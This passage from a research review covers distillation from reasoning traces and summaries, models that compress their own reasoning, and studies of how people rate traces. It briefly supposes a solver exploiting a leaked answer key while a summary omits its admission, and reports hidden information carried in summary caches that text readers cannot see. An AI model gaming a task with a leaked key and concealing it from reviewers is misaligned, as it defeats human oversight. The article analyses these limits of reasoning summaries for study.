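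Training on actions alone gave better results than no training in all four of Kopiczko and colleagues' settings, but clearly worse results than training on full traces in two of them. Leaving out the reasoning lowered performance even more in another experiment, in which Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on simulated tasks and tested it on AppWorld. The model completed 74.5% of the test tasks when the training data included the teacher's reasoning, 56.1% when an empty block replaced the reasoning, and 25.2% without training. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, removing the reasoning lowered the score by 14 to 18 points.

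The two experiments probably differ in how they treat the empty block. Lee and colleagues trained on all tokens of each turn, which would include the empty block, so their student may have learned to skip its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* measured this effect in Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on chemistry answers without traces. When the empty block counted towards the loss, only 60% of the model's responses to GSM8K problems still contained a complete trace. Accuracy was 80% overall but 98% among responses with a trace. Masking the block preserved most traces in this model. It didn't help Olmo-3-7B, which kept complete traces in 69% of responses with masking and 80% without.

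Another option is to keep the reasoning in the input but not train the student to imitate it. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, used this approach for Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion parameters. Their loss covers the teacher's commands and the markers that end the reasoning and the turn. For the reasoning tokens, they calculate how far the model has moved from its starting point:

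$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[\log p_0(y_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t)\bigr], \qquad \text{penalty} = e^{R} - R - 1$$

Here $n$ is the number of reasoning tokens in one record, and each probability is conditional on the preceding text. The penalty is zero when $R$ is zero and grows as $R$ moves away from zero in either direction. Because $R$ is an average, tokens that become more likely can offset tokens that become less likely, so the penalty limits only the overall shift.

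The trained model completed 69.1% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 63.3% for the original model in the same test setup. A control trained with the same data and loss, but without accounting for the rounding of weights for release, scored 63.5%. The updates were so small that this rounding erased about two-thirds of their size. Sandha and colleagues did not compare their method with training on the reasoning, so it isn't clear whether masking the reasoning helped.

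*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using agents that performed household tasks in a text-based simulation. A second model corrected the agent's actions and, in one version, rewrote its reasoning to fit. Agents succeeded 45.7% of the time when trained on corrected actions alone, 43.2% when the rewritten reasoning was included, and 24.6% with no training. In unfamiliar settings, the two kinds of training differed by half a point. Adding post-hoc reasoning therefore didn't help here, although in CoT-Proxy it helped when it was placed outside the block.

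### Summaries from a closed model

A developer who can't see a teacher's reasoning may still receive a summary of it. Kopiczko and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends for efficient, high-volume work. They placed the unedited summaries from OpenAI's API after the empty block. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The SWE-bench figures are from single runs.

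| Student | Training target | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Action only | 35.1 ± 3.9 | 18.0 |
| | Summary | 48.2 ± 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Action only | 44.4 ± 5.0 | 27.8 |
| | Summary | 59.1 ± 2.8 | 35.2 |

The summaries added 13 to 15 points on AppWorld, and this time the gain was statistically significant for both students. Using a better teacher helped at least as much. Luna completes 89.3% of the test tasks, and training on its actions alone gave the 32B student a higher score than any of the targets from the Qwen teacher. The SWE-bench scores aren't comparable across teachers, because Luna's students trained on 2,970 successful records instead of 250 unfiltered ones.

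Placement mattered here too. With Luna's summaries inside the reasoning block, the 4B student scored 33.9 ± 1.6%, no better than with actions alone. Luna's full traces are hidden, so the summaries could not be compared with them.

The developer has little control over such summaries. OpenAI's API reference describes them as a debugging aid and lists automatic, concise and detailed options. A respondent in the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* confirmed that the concise setting was returning empty summaries for several models. Kopiczko and colleagues requested detailed summaries and treated missing ones as empty. They also warn that a provider's terms may restrict using its outputs to train other models.

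### A closed model's summaries in mathematics

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (March 2026), Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov got far worse results from a closed model's summaries. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three epochs on about 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic. The table gives Llama's accuracy on MATH500 in percent.

| Training target | GPT-5.4 mini as teacher | DeepSeek-R1 as teacher |
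|---|---|---|
| Answers | 13.0 | 44.0 |
| Summaries and answers | 16.4 | 45.8 |
| Longer traces and answers | 52.4 (synthetic) | 59.6 (original) |

The untrained student scored 42.1%. Training on the longer traces raised its score by only 10 points, so the 36-point gap between those traces and GPT-5.4 mini's summaries arose mostly because training on the summaries and answers lowered the student's score.

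The summaries can't be the whole problem, because the student did even worse when trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone. But a second student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 68.4% after training on the answers alone and only 19.8% after training on both summaries and answers. Summaries of R1's traces, which had a similar length and style, did not cause such a drop. Zhang and colleagues don't identify the cause. The R1 column better shows what a summary loses, because the teacher is the same throughout. The gap there between summaries and full traces is about 14 points.

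GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are mostly first-person prose under bold headings, with a median of 592 tokens. Some include intermediate results, but others give only a plan. One summary, for a vector problem, lists the quantities to compute and the equations to solve but gives none of the values. For the cinema problem, such a summary might read, "I'll work out the total number of seats, then subtract the empty ones."

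### Task, student or layout

The degree of compression doesn't explain why summaries worked for agents and not here. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries are about 0.24 times as long as its hidden traces. With the Qwen teacher, the agents' summaries have ratios of 0.21 on AppWorld and 0.25 on SWE-bench.

Agent tasks and mathematics problems differ in what a summary has to contain. The agent's reasoning averages about 100 tokens per turn and leads to one decision, which fits in a sentence. The agent then writes code to do any counting and reads the result on the next turn, so the student needs almost nothing beyond a plan without values. In a mathematics problem, no program supplies the values, so a student that has learned to write only the plan still has to calculate them itself.

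The students also differ. Kopiczko and colleagues' students could already reason at length and only had to learn from the summaries how to use an unfamiliar set of tools. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, so it had to learn from the training text both how to reason and how much. Li and colleagues' claim that small students learn poorly from long traces doesn't fit this case, because the 8B student did best with the longest text. The agents' training was also gentler, with small updates and a penalty for drifting, which may be why their performance didn't fall below its starting point.

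Layout is the only one of the three explanations that has been tested in isolation. With the task, student and summaries held constant, moving the summary into the reasoning block lowered the 4B agent's score by 11 points with one teacher and 14 with the other. Inside the block, the summary did worse than the full trace, as it had for Griot and colleagues' students. Zhang and colleagues' student presumably also learned to write the summary as its only reasoning before the answer. The results therefore agree better than they first appear to, because summaries have done badly when they replaced the student's reasoning and well when they were added to it.

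The evidence for the second half of that statement comes only from agents. A fair test in mathematics would train a student that already reasons, with each summary placed after a masked empty block, and let it reason freely when used. If this student improved more than one trained on answers alone, layout would explain most of the disagreement. If not, the summaries probably help only on tasks where a program does the calculating.

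## Models that summarise while they reason

Some models summarise their own reasoning as they work, and each summary replaces the reasoning it condenses. If a summary omits a fact that the model needs later, the solution can fail. When a summary is only a training target, as in the cases discussed so far, an omission can affect only what the student learns.

Developers take this risk mainly to save memory. A model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in its context, and later tokens use them through attention. These lists make up the KV cache, which grows with every token. *ZoomR* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cache takes up more than 16 GB when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes eight responses of 16,000 tokens at once.

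A long context can also make a model less accurate. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a list of 64 unrelated multiplication problems. It solved 46.9% overall but under 5% of the last few. When they cut the trace every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from only the last 256 tokens, it solved 74.0%.

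### Reason, summarise, remove, continue

The model reasons until it reaches a natural break or a fixed number of tokens. It or a separate model then summarises that stretch. A program removes the original reasoning from the context, and the model continues from the question, the summaries so far and sometimes the last few words of the removed reasoning. This repeats until the model gives an answer.

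In the cinema problem, the model can finish the solution if its summary of the first stretch of reasoning includes "126 seats in total". If the summary contains only "I have found the total number of seats", the model has to multiply again or guess the total before subtracting 38.

Systems remove the original reasoning in one of two ways. Some start a new context containing only the text of the summary. Others use an attention mask, which stops later tokens from attending to the original but keeps the summary's keys and values. Because the model computed these while it could still attend to the original, they can hold information that the summary's words don't. Either kind of system can also store a copy of the original elsewhere and restore it when the model needs it.

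### Adding summaries to existing traces

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, built their training data from 228,000 traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They first had to decide where to cut each trace. Strong language models did this badly when asked to divide a whole trace at once, so the researchers gave them a smaller task. A program splits the trace into sentences, and a GPT-5 model scores each gap between sentences from 0 (mid-thought) to 3 (a major change of topic). The program then chooses the cuts that maximise

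$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{b} s_b - 0.5\,\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $K$ is the number of blocks, $s_b$ is the score of each chosen cut, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the block lengths. The first term favours natural breaks. The second prevents a division into one huge block and several tiny ones.

A GPT-5 model then writes a summary of each block, called a memento. The prompt sets a target of about a tenth of the block's tokens and a limit of a fifth. It also forbids new reasoning, so the summariser may not derive a value or correct a mistake. In practice, the mementos average 194 tokens for blocks of 1,150, or about a sixth.

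A second call to the model grades each memento out of 10, mostly on the formulas, values and methods it keeps, and returns specific feedback on any that score below 8. Only 28% passed at the first attempt, but 92% passed after feedback. In one example, a block sets up a recurrence for the probability that two basketball teams are tied after six games. The first memento gave a plan to use dynamic programming but left out the recurrence, which the second included. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a similar problem, sometimes giving a plan without values.

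In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a simpler procedure on a million mathematics traces. They cut each trace at words such as "wait" and "hmm" and labelled each piece as scratch work. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then wrote an outcome for each piece, giving its main conclusion and any equation or number that conclusion depends on. The pieces average 689 tokens and the outcomes 103. For ZoomR, Yang and colleagues had a Llama model of the same size reduce each paragraph to a phrase of 10 to 12 tokens, such as a list of the side lengths found so far.

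In all three datasets, the teacher wrote the whole trace before anyone added summaries, so it could still see every earlier step. If the summary in the cinema problem omits 126 and the next block begins "126 − 38 = 88", training with the original hidden rewards the student for producing a number that its visible text doesn't contain. This could teach it to guess, or to recalculate without writing the steps down. MEMENTO's feedback loop should make such gaps rarer. But its summariser sees all the blocks at once, so it can pick out the facts that later blocks will use. A student that summarises as it goes has to choose those facts before the later blocks exist.

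### What it costs to hide the original

Kontonis and colleagues trained their models in two stages. The models first learned to write blocks and mementos with all earlier text visible. In the second stage, each block was masked once its memento was complete. The loss covered both the reasoning and the mementos. The table shows average accuracy on 11 mathematics competitions, in percent, and the peak size of the KV cache. The control models were trained on the same traces without mementos.

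| Model | Accuracy before training | Control accuracy | MEMENTO accuracy | Control memory (GB) | MEMENTO memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.3 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 2.82 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 55.1 | 51.4 | 48.7 | 3.48 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.7 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 4.51 | 1.74 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 52.7 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 3.78 | 3.43 |

Memory fell by more than 60% in the first three models. It fell much less in Olmo, because three-quarters of its layers already attend to only the last 4,096 tokens. MEMENTO lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 4.1 points compared with the controls. In every model, the controls lost more than that just from further training on QwQ's traces.

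Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score with MEMENTO to 49.4%, level with a control that had no reinforcement learning. Because the reward depended only on accuracy, the model began to write fewer and longer blocks, which use more memory. The researchers capped blocks at 7,000 tokens, but peak memory still rose to 1.48 GB. MEMENTO can also lengthen the output even when it saves memory. On one problem, Qwen3-8B wrote 31,000 tokens with MEMENTO and 10,000 without it.

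Sarwar and colleagues first measured the effect of the outcomes when the scratch work stays visible. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 71.0% to 73.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and from 63.6% to 68.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The gains of 3.66% and 8.08% reported in the paper are relative increases. About 90% of the Qwen model's gain comes from two small competition tests, where it answered about 11 more questions correctly.

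The extra tokens may explain part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced every token in the outcomes with a meaningless symbol, the Nemotron model still reached 72.2%. In MEMENTO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did slightly worse after training on traces with visible summaries (mementos) than after training on the original traces, whether it trained on 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Removing the scratch work after each outcome saved about 85% of the context but lowered the Nemotron model's average from 73.6% to 67.2%, below the 71.0% it reached with ordinary traces. On AIME24, it solved five fewer of the 30 problems. Sarwar and colleagues give two likely reasons. A cut at "wait" can fall in the middle of a step, leaving no conclusion to put in the outcome, and the summariser sometimes misses a conclusion that is there. Neither fault matters much while the scratch work is still in the context.

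MEMENTO's mementos are about as short relative to their blocks as the Nemotron model's summaries, but hiding the blocks hurt performance less. On MATH500, the Nemotron model lost 3.6 points when its scratch work was removed, while Qwen3-8B with MEMENTO scored about the same as its control. MEMENTO's better block boundaries and its feedback on summaries may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and data.

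### Information outside the text

MEMENTO and Structured Thoughts both hide the original reasoning block with a mask, so their models keep the summary's keys and values, which were computed while the block was visible. To test how much these matter, Kontonis and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write each summary as usual, then recomputed the summary's keys and values with the block hidden. The summary's text stayed the same, but accuracy on AIME24 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

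Some of this drop may be due to unfamiliar input, because the model had trained only with the original kind of keys and values. A second test shows more directly that the original keys and values carry extra information. The researchers inserted a random five-digit code into a block and trained a small network to read the digits from the stored keys and values. The network recovered 65% of the digits from that block's memento, even though the memento's text had nothing to do with the code. It recovered 27% from the next memento, which the model wrote after the block was gone, compared with 10% by chance.

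A person who reads only the mementos therefore sees part of the information the model uses. Good accuracy with a mask doesn't show that the text alone is a sufficient record, since the hidden information may make up for what the text omits.

### A dropped number and how to get it back

LightThinker condenses reasoning even further and writes no readable summary. It replaces each step with seven or nine special tokens whose keys and values store a compressed version. *LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it failed on a GSM8K problem whose solution needed the numbers 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000. After the second compression, only 4,000 and 24,000 remained, and the model wrote 4,000 in its final solution where it needed another value. It had already reached the correct answer in its earlier reasoning. The paper reports that such failures are common on GSM8K, although the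 model's average accuracy on four tests had barely changed.

LightThinker++ uses written summaries and makes the removal reversible. The model can archive a step, which leaves only its summary in the context, reopen the step to see the full text, and close it again. In another GSM8K problem, the model had worked out that John has two Lego sets, but the summary didn't preserve this clearly. The model reopened the step, found the number and continued.

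The training data also avoid the mismatch described above. While the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on a problem, a program hid each step as soon as the teacher archived it, so the teacher had to continue from its own summaries, as the student will.

ZoomR brings back details without a request from the model. It keeps the full KV cache in ordinary computer memory and only a selection on the graphics processor. For each summary, it averages the keys of the summary's tokens into one vector $\bar{k}_i$. At the end of each sentence, every attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) scores each summary by

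$$\alpha_i = q \cdot \bar{k}_i$$

where $q$ is the head's query, a vector that represents what the current token is looking for. Each head votes for its highest-scoring summaries. The program loads the full paragraphs behind those with the most votes, and only the summaries for the others that received a vote. On MATH500, reopening one paragraph at a time instead of two lowered accuracy by 3%, while reopening more than two added about 1%.

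The table shows average accuracy in percent for both systems. The systems used different tests and training data, so accuracies are best compared within each row.

| System and student | Full context | Summaries only | Summaries with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomR, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 43.9 | 51.0 |
| ZoomR, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2 | 43.7 | 51.3 |
| LightThinker++, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5 | 53.0 | 61.6 |
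| LightThinker++, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 53.6 | 60.0 |

Retrieval adds six to nine points in every row, which suggests that much of the harm comes from missing details. ZoomR loses the most without retrieval, perhaps because 12 tokens can't hold much. The LightThinker++ models needed the original more often on harder questions. Reopening and closing steps made up 21.5% of Qwen's memory actions on graduate-level science, compared with 5.8% on a test of general knowledge.

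Both systems still save a lot of memory. LightThinker++ cut the largest context the Qwen model had to handle by 69.9%, from 3,120 tokens to 940. ZoomR used less than a twentieth of the graphics memory of a full cache, and less than a quarter of what was needed when the full cache was also kept in ordinary memory. But it generates text more slowly because it keeps moving data between graphics memory and ordinary memory.

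### Training a summariser on what comes next

In all these systems, another model determines what counts as important in the summaries used for training. Cao and Xie trained a summariser without reference summaries. A second model, the solver, does the reasoning and doesn't change during training. They define a good summary as one from which the solver would continue as it would have from its full reasoning.

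They collected about 2,500 mathematics questions that the solver had not finished after 4,096 tokens. From each of these unfinished traces, the solver wrote eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. The summariser then condenses the trace, except for its last 128 tokens, which stay as they are. The summary and these last tokens form the state $s$ that replaces the full reasoning $a$. For each token $y_i$ of a continuation, the researchers calculate

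$$\Delta_i(s) = \log \pi(y_i \mid Q, s, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid Q, a, y_{<i})$$

where $\pi$ is the solver's probability and $Q$ is the question with its instructions. The difference is negative if the token is less likely after the summary than after the full reasoning. Averaged over all tokens, it estimates the negative of the KL divergence, the measure that Kopiczko and colleagues used for their replay penalty.

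A plain average has a flaw. Most tokens follow from the last few sentences, so the summariser could score well by copying the end of the trace. Cao and Xie therefore give each token the weight

$$w_i = \max\bigl(0,\,-\Delta_i(s^{\text{tail}})\bigr)$$

where $s^{\text{tail}}$ is a copy of the last 640 tokens. A token counts only if the solver needs earlier reasoning to predict it. The reward for one continuation, called Delta-KL, is

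$$R(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \min\bigl(\Delta_i(s),\,0\bigr)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The minimum prevents gains on some tokens from hiding losses on others. The researchers average the reward over the continuations and subtract 1 if the summary reaches its 512-token limit.

Suppose a continuation uses the number 126. The solver gives it a probability of 0.8 after the full reasoning, 0.1 after the copied ending and 0.4 after a summary. The token's weight is $\log(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.08$ and its difference is $\log(0.4/0.8) \approx -0.69$. If no other token has any weight, the reward is −0.69. A summary that omits 126 and leaves its probability at 0.1 gets a reward of −2.08. The best possible reward is 0.

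For each question, the summariser writes eight summaries, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. Training a 4-billion-parameter summariser took five to six hours on three graphics processors and did not use the correct answers to the questions.

In use, the program repeats the cycle every 4,096 tokens. Unlike MEMENTO, it passes on only text. The table shows accuracy in percent when the solver, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, can write up to 32,000 tokens. The first three tests are mathematics competitions. In Zebra puzzles, the solver works out who lives in which house. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets. Futoshiki is a number grid with inequality signs.

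| Test | No summaries | Untrained summariser | Trained summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 53.4 | 59.6 | 61.1 |
| BeyondAIME | 31.8 | 35.2 | 36.6 |
| HMMT 2025 | 29.9 | 34.1 | 35.7 |
| Zebra | 48.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| Sokoban | 37.5 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| Futoshiki | 45.2 | 34.2 | 46.1 |

Cao and Xie report gains of up to 7.7 points on mathematics and 12 on puzzles, but they measure these against different baselines. The 7.7-point gain is on AIME, compared with reasoning without summaries, and an untrained summariser already provides 6.2 of those points. The 12-point gain is on Futoshiki, compared with the untrained summariser, and the trained one is only 0.9 points better than using no summaries. Training thus adds little in mathematics. In Sokoban and Futoshiki, summaries lower performance until the summariser is trained, after which they improve it slightly.

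With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the trained summariser's lead over plain reasoning on AIME grew to 10.3 points, but its lead over the untrained summariser across all the mathematics problems disappeared. A method that makes repeated full attempts, carrying a summary from one to the next, did 4.2 points better on those problems.

### Shorter summaries alone do harm

The untrained summariser often ran into the length limit, so the improvement might have come just from learning to finish in time. To check this, Cao and Xie trained a smaller summariser, with 1.7 billion parameters, using only the length penalty, which is one of the reward's two parts. They tested it on AIME with the same solver.

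| Summariser | Summaries cut off | Median length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.6% | 502 | 55.3 |
| Untrained, with a higher limit | 31.8% | 513 | 54.6 |
| Length penalty only | 1.7% | 139 | 48.1 |
| Full reward | 24.5% | 419 | 59.3 |

The length penalty made the summaries much shorter and almost eliminated cut-offs, but accuracy fell seven points below the untrained summariser's and below the 53.4% that the solver reached without summaries. Giving the untrained summariser more room reduced cut-offs without improving accuracy. So the gain comes from what the summaries contain.

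### Is a useful summary an accurate one?

Delta-KL partly tests fidelity, because it compares the summary with the solver's actual reasoning, whether or not that reasoning was right. If a cinema trace contains the mistake $14 \times 9 = 116$, the solver's continuations will use 116. Changing it to 126 in the summary makes those continuations less likely, although a reward for correct final answers would favour the change.

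Training also improved fidelity on measures that the reward did not include. Cao and Xie used a program to extract items such as numbers, grid entries and moves from each trace and its summary. In mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter solver, the share of summary items that were missing from the trace or contradicted it fell from 29.5% to 6.8%. The share of trace items that the summary kept rose from 22% to 27%, and from 33% to 57% in Futoshiki.

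But a summary can support the right continuation and still be a poor record. In the multiplication test, one trained summary lists Problems 1 to 12 as finished and their answers as verified "where possible", but it gives none of the answers, so a person couldn't check them from the summary. The solver didn't need them and went on to get 63 of the 64 problems right.

Another trained summary contradicts itself. It describes the centres of four circles in a geometry problem as found, then describes the fourth as unfinished. The solver completed the fourth and answered correctly, so this mistake did not harm the continuation.

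The test also doesn't detect when a summary omits information that the solver can get from elsewhere. In the quiz about metals, the leaked answer key stays in the prompt when a summary replaces the reasoning. Even if the trace contained an admission that the solver had used the key, a summary could leave it out with little effect on what the solver writes next, although it would be the most important sentence in the trace for a reviewer. Facts that matter only after the 1,024 tokens of a continuation don't affect the reward either. The same is true of omissions that the solver can repair by working something out again. Cao and Xie suggest this as a reason why the untrained summariser caught up at the longest limit.

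Some omissions are deliberate. Cao and Xie's prompt tells the summariser to drop false starts and repeated checks, and MEMENTO's grader gives a point for leaving out wrong intermediate steps. Leaving these out suits a solver that no longer needs them, but a reviewer may want to know which approaches failed and whether the solver checked its result. None of these experiments included human ratings of the summaries.

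Continuation is therefore a sound test of whether a summary can serve as working memory for a particular solver, provided that the solver sees only the text. It can't show that the summary is complete. Across the five settings Cao and Xie measured, the trained summaries kept only 24% to 59% of the items in the original reasoning. Many of those items were surely redundant, but the solver's success doesn't show which of the missing items a reviewer would have needed.

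## How readers judge traces and summaries

Developers often show users a model's reasoning, in full or as a summary, but the text that people find easiest to follow may not be the best text for training. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati at Arizona State University studied both questions in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). They trained student models on four kinds of reasoning text and asked people to rate each kind.

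### One question, four texts

The questions come from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. Each prompt lists dated facts about a person and asks, for example, which other position the person held while holding a given one. One question concerns Thomas Wenski, who became an auxiliary bishop on 24 June 1997. The right answer is titular bishop, which has the same date in the list. The wrong options include President of Vietnam, from 1999 to 2001. Answering takes only one or two facts and a comparison of dates.

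DeepSeek-R1 answered the training questions, and the researchers kept the traces that ended in the right answer. GPT-4o-mini summarised each trace in under 100 words. The researchers also gave it the question, trace and answer, told it that the answer was correct, and had it write a post-hoc explanation. A program produced the fourth kind, called correct traces, by filling in a template with the type of time relation and the facts that answer the question.

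R1's trace for the Wenski question has about 270 words. It lists nine other positions with their dates and rules out eight. The 53-word summary mentions only two of the rejected positions. The correct trace, at 38 words, classifies the relation as "equal" and copies the fact about the titular bishop without comparing any dates.

### What the students learned

The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. R1's full traces gave the highest accuracy for all except Qwen3-8B, with the largest gain for the smallest Llama. Correct traces did worse than summaries and explanations for every student. The paper shows the accuracies in a chart, and its text gives only their order.

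A companion paper by the same researchers, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), compares the correct traces with bare answers and deliberately incorrect traces. To make an incorrect trace, the researchers put a wrong relation and a wrong fact into the template but kept the right answer after it. They also used two other datasets, MARCO (search queries with web passages) and bAbI (short texts that test simple deductions). The table gives accuracy in percent.

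| Dataset | Student | Answer only | Correct trace | Incorrect trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

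On CoTemp QA, all three students did worse with correct traces than with no trace. A likely reason is that the template makes the student name the relation before writing down any dates. The students found the right facts about 80% of the time but named the right relation only 39% to 60% of the time. R1's traces and the summaries put the dates before the conclusion.

The first study also found that every student did worse with incorrect traces than with summaries. If both papers describe the same runs, summaries must have beaten bare answers for the two smallest students.

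Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven rows. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the form of a trace but not its content. In one of their examples, a student copies an irrelevant fact about the Royal Air Force College and still correctly answers "History Museum of Armenia", which is possible because the relevant fact is still in the prompt. In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment, shuffled rationales placed before the answer did far more harm, perhaps because scrambled text is harder to generate than a fixed template.

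The companion paper also reports no significant association between correct traces and correct answers in students trained on incorrect traces. This is unsurprising, because their training paired every right answer with a wrong trace, so it is weak evidence that the content of ordinary traces doesn't matter. On MARCO, both students scored five to six points higher with correct traces than with incorrect ones.

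### How people rated the texts

For each kind of text, the researchers recruited 25 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. (The first paper's introduction gives the total as 125, but its methods describe only these four groups.) Each person saw one kind of text for the same five questions, along with the facts and the model's answer, and rated statements about the text from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated how demanding the work was.

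| Statement or question | Full trace | Summary | Explanation | Correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
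| It is consistent with the facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

On the first six statements, full traces average 3.40, explanations 4.28, summaries 4.48 and correct traces 4.77, so summaries are much closer to correct traces than to full traces. Summaries also caused the least frustration and took less effort than correct traces. The papers report the figures as medians, but an ordinary median of whole-number ratings would be a whole or half number, so they are probably averages or interpolated medians.

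The differences between full traces and summaries were statistically significant on every measure except mental demand. The reported tests contain some errors, including two different statistics for the same comparison. But the gap is about a point on a five-point scale and appears on every statement, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces repetitive and struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself. They asked for shorter formats that highlight assumptions and turning points. Summaries usually leave out the model's self-corrections.

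### Impressions of faithfulness

The study groups two of the statements, one about gaps and one about consistency with the facts, under "faithfulness". Ratings on these statements record whether the text looks complete and matches the passage, not whether it reflects what produced the answer. Raters thought the full traces had more gaps than their summaries, even though a summary leaves out most of the steps, so the ratings for gaps seem to depend partly on how easy the text is to read.

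The correct traces also scored highest for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion. According to the study, a program wrote these traces from a template, so they can't describe how any model reached the answer, and finding that out requires a behavioural test.

Raters of summaries couldn't judge fidelity because they never saw the traces. One summary adds that the politician Gilbert Collard joined a new party "after his time in the European Parliament". The trace dates both events to 2022 but doesn't give their order. One of the post-hoc explanations contains a clearer error. The right answer lists Premier of Quebec and Speaker of the Senate as the two offices that Pierre-Joseph-Olivier Chauveau held while he was in Canada's House of Commons. The explanation rejects the Senate post on the grounds that nobody can sit in both chambers. The published ratings are averages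 over five questions, so they don't show whether any rater noticed these problems.

### Should the two texts be separate?

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose training traces for accuracy alone and create explanations for users separately. This advice is sensible because the ratings in their experiment poorly predicted training value, and a developer can train on one text and display another.

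The experiment doesn't show that making a text more readable makes it worse for training, because the four kinds of text also differ in length, style, author and content. Length alone could explain much of the pattern, since a longer trace gives a student more worked steps and a person more to read. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test a long trace that is well organised and free of repetition. In the DRP experiment, tidying a student's own traces raised its accuracy and shortened its output, but people did not rate the edited text.

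The setting is also narrow. The students had at most 8 billion parameters, and the prompt already contained the answer to each question. Training sequences were limited to 1,024 tokens, including the facts and the question. The Wenski example fits within that limit, but if the software cut off longer examples, they would have lost the end of the trace and the answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about traces of thousands of tokens. But Griot and colleagues' larger experiment supports the finding that students usually learn more from full traces than from summaries.

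### Do readers catch mistakes?

A text can be easy to read without helping readers judge whether an answer is correct. Two of the same researchers tested this in a later study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The study gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants, who judged eight answers apiece and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The table gives percentages, and the figures for wrong answers accepted are calculated from others in the paper.

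| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| Summary of the trace | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Full trace | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 |

Neither traces nor summaries helped people reject wrong answers. Full traces mainly led people to accept more right answers. With about 200 judgments per condition, the four-point difference in accuracy between summaries and full traces is about eight judgments, so it may be due to chance. Palod and colleagues say that traces increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that measure, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47%, compared with 44% for summaries and 42% for full traces.

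A larger experiment also found no benefit from summaries. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten logic problems with a model's help. Summaries raised participants' trust in the model but not their scores. Full traces from an open-weight model lowered their scores. The full traces appeared before the answer and the summaries beside it, so length may not be the only reason their effects differed.

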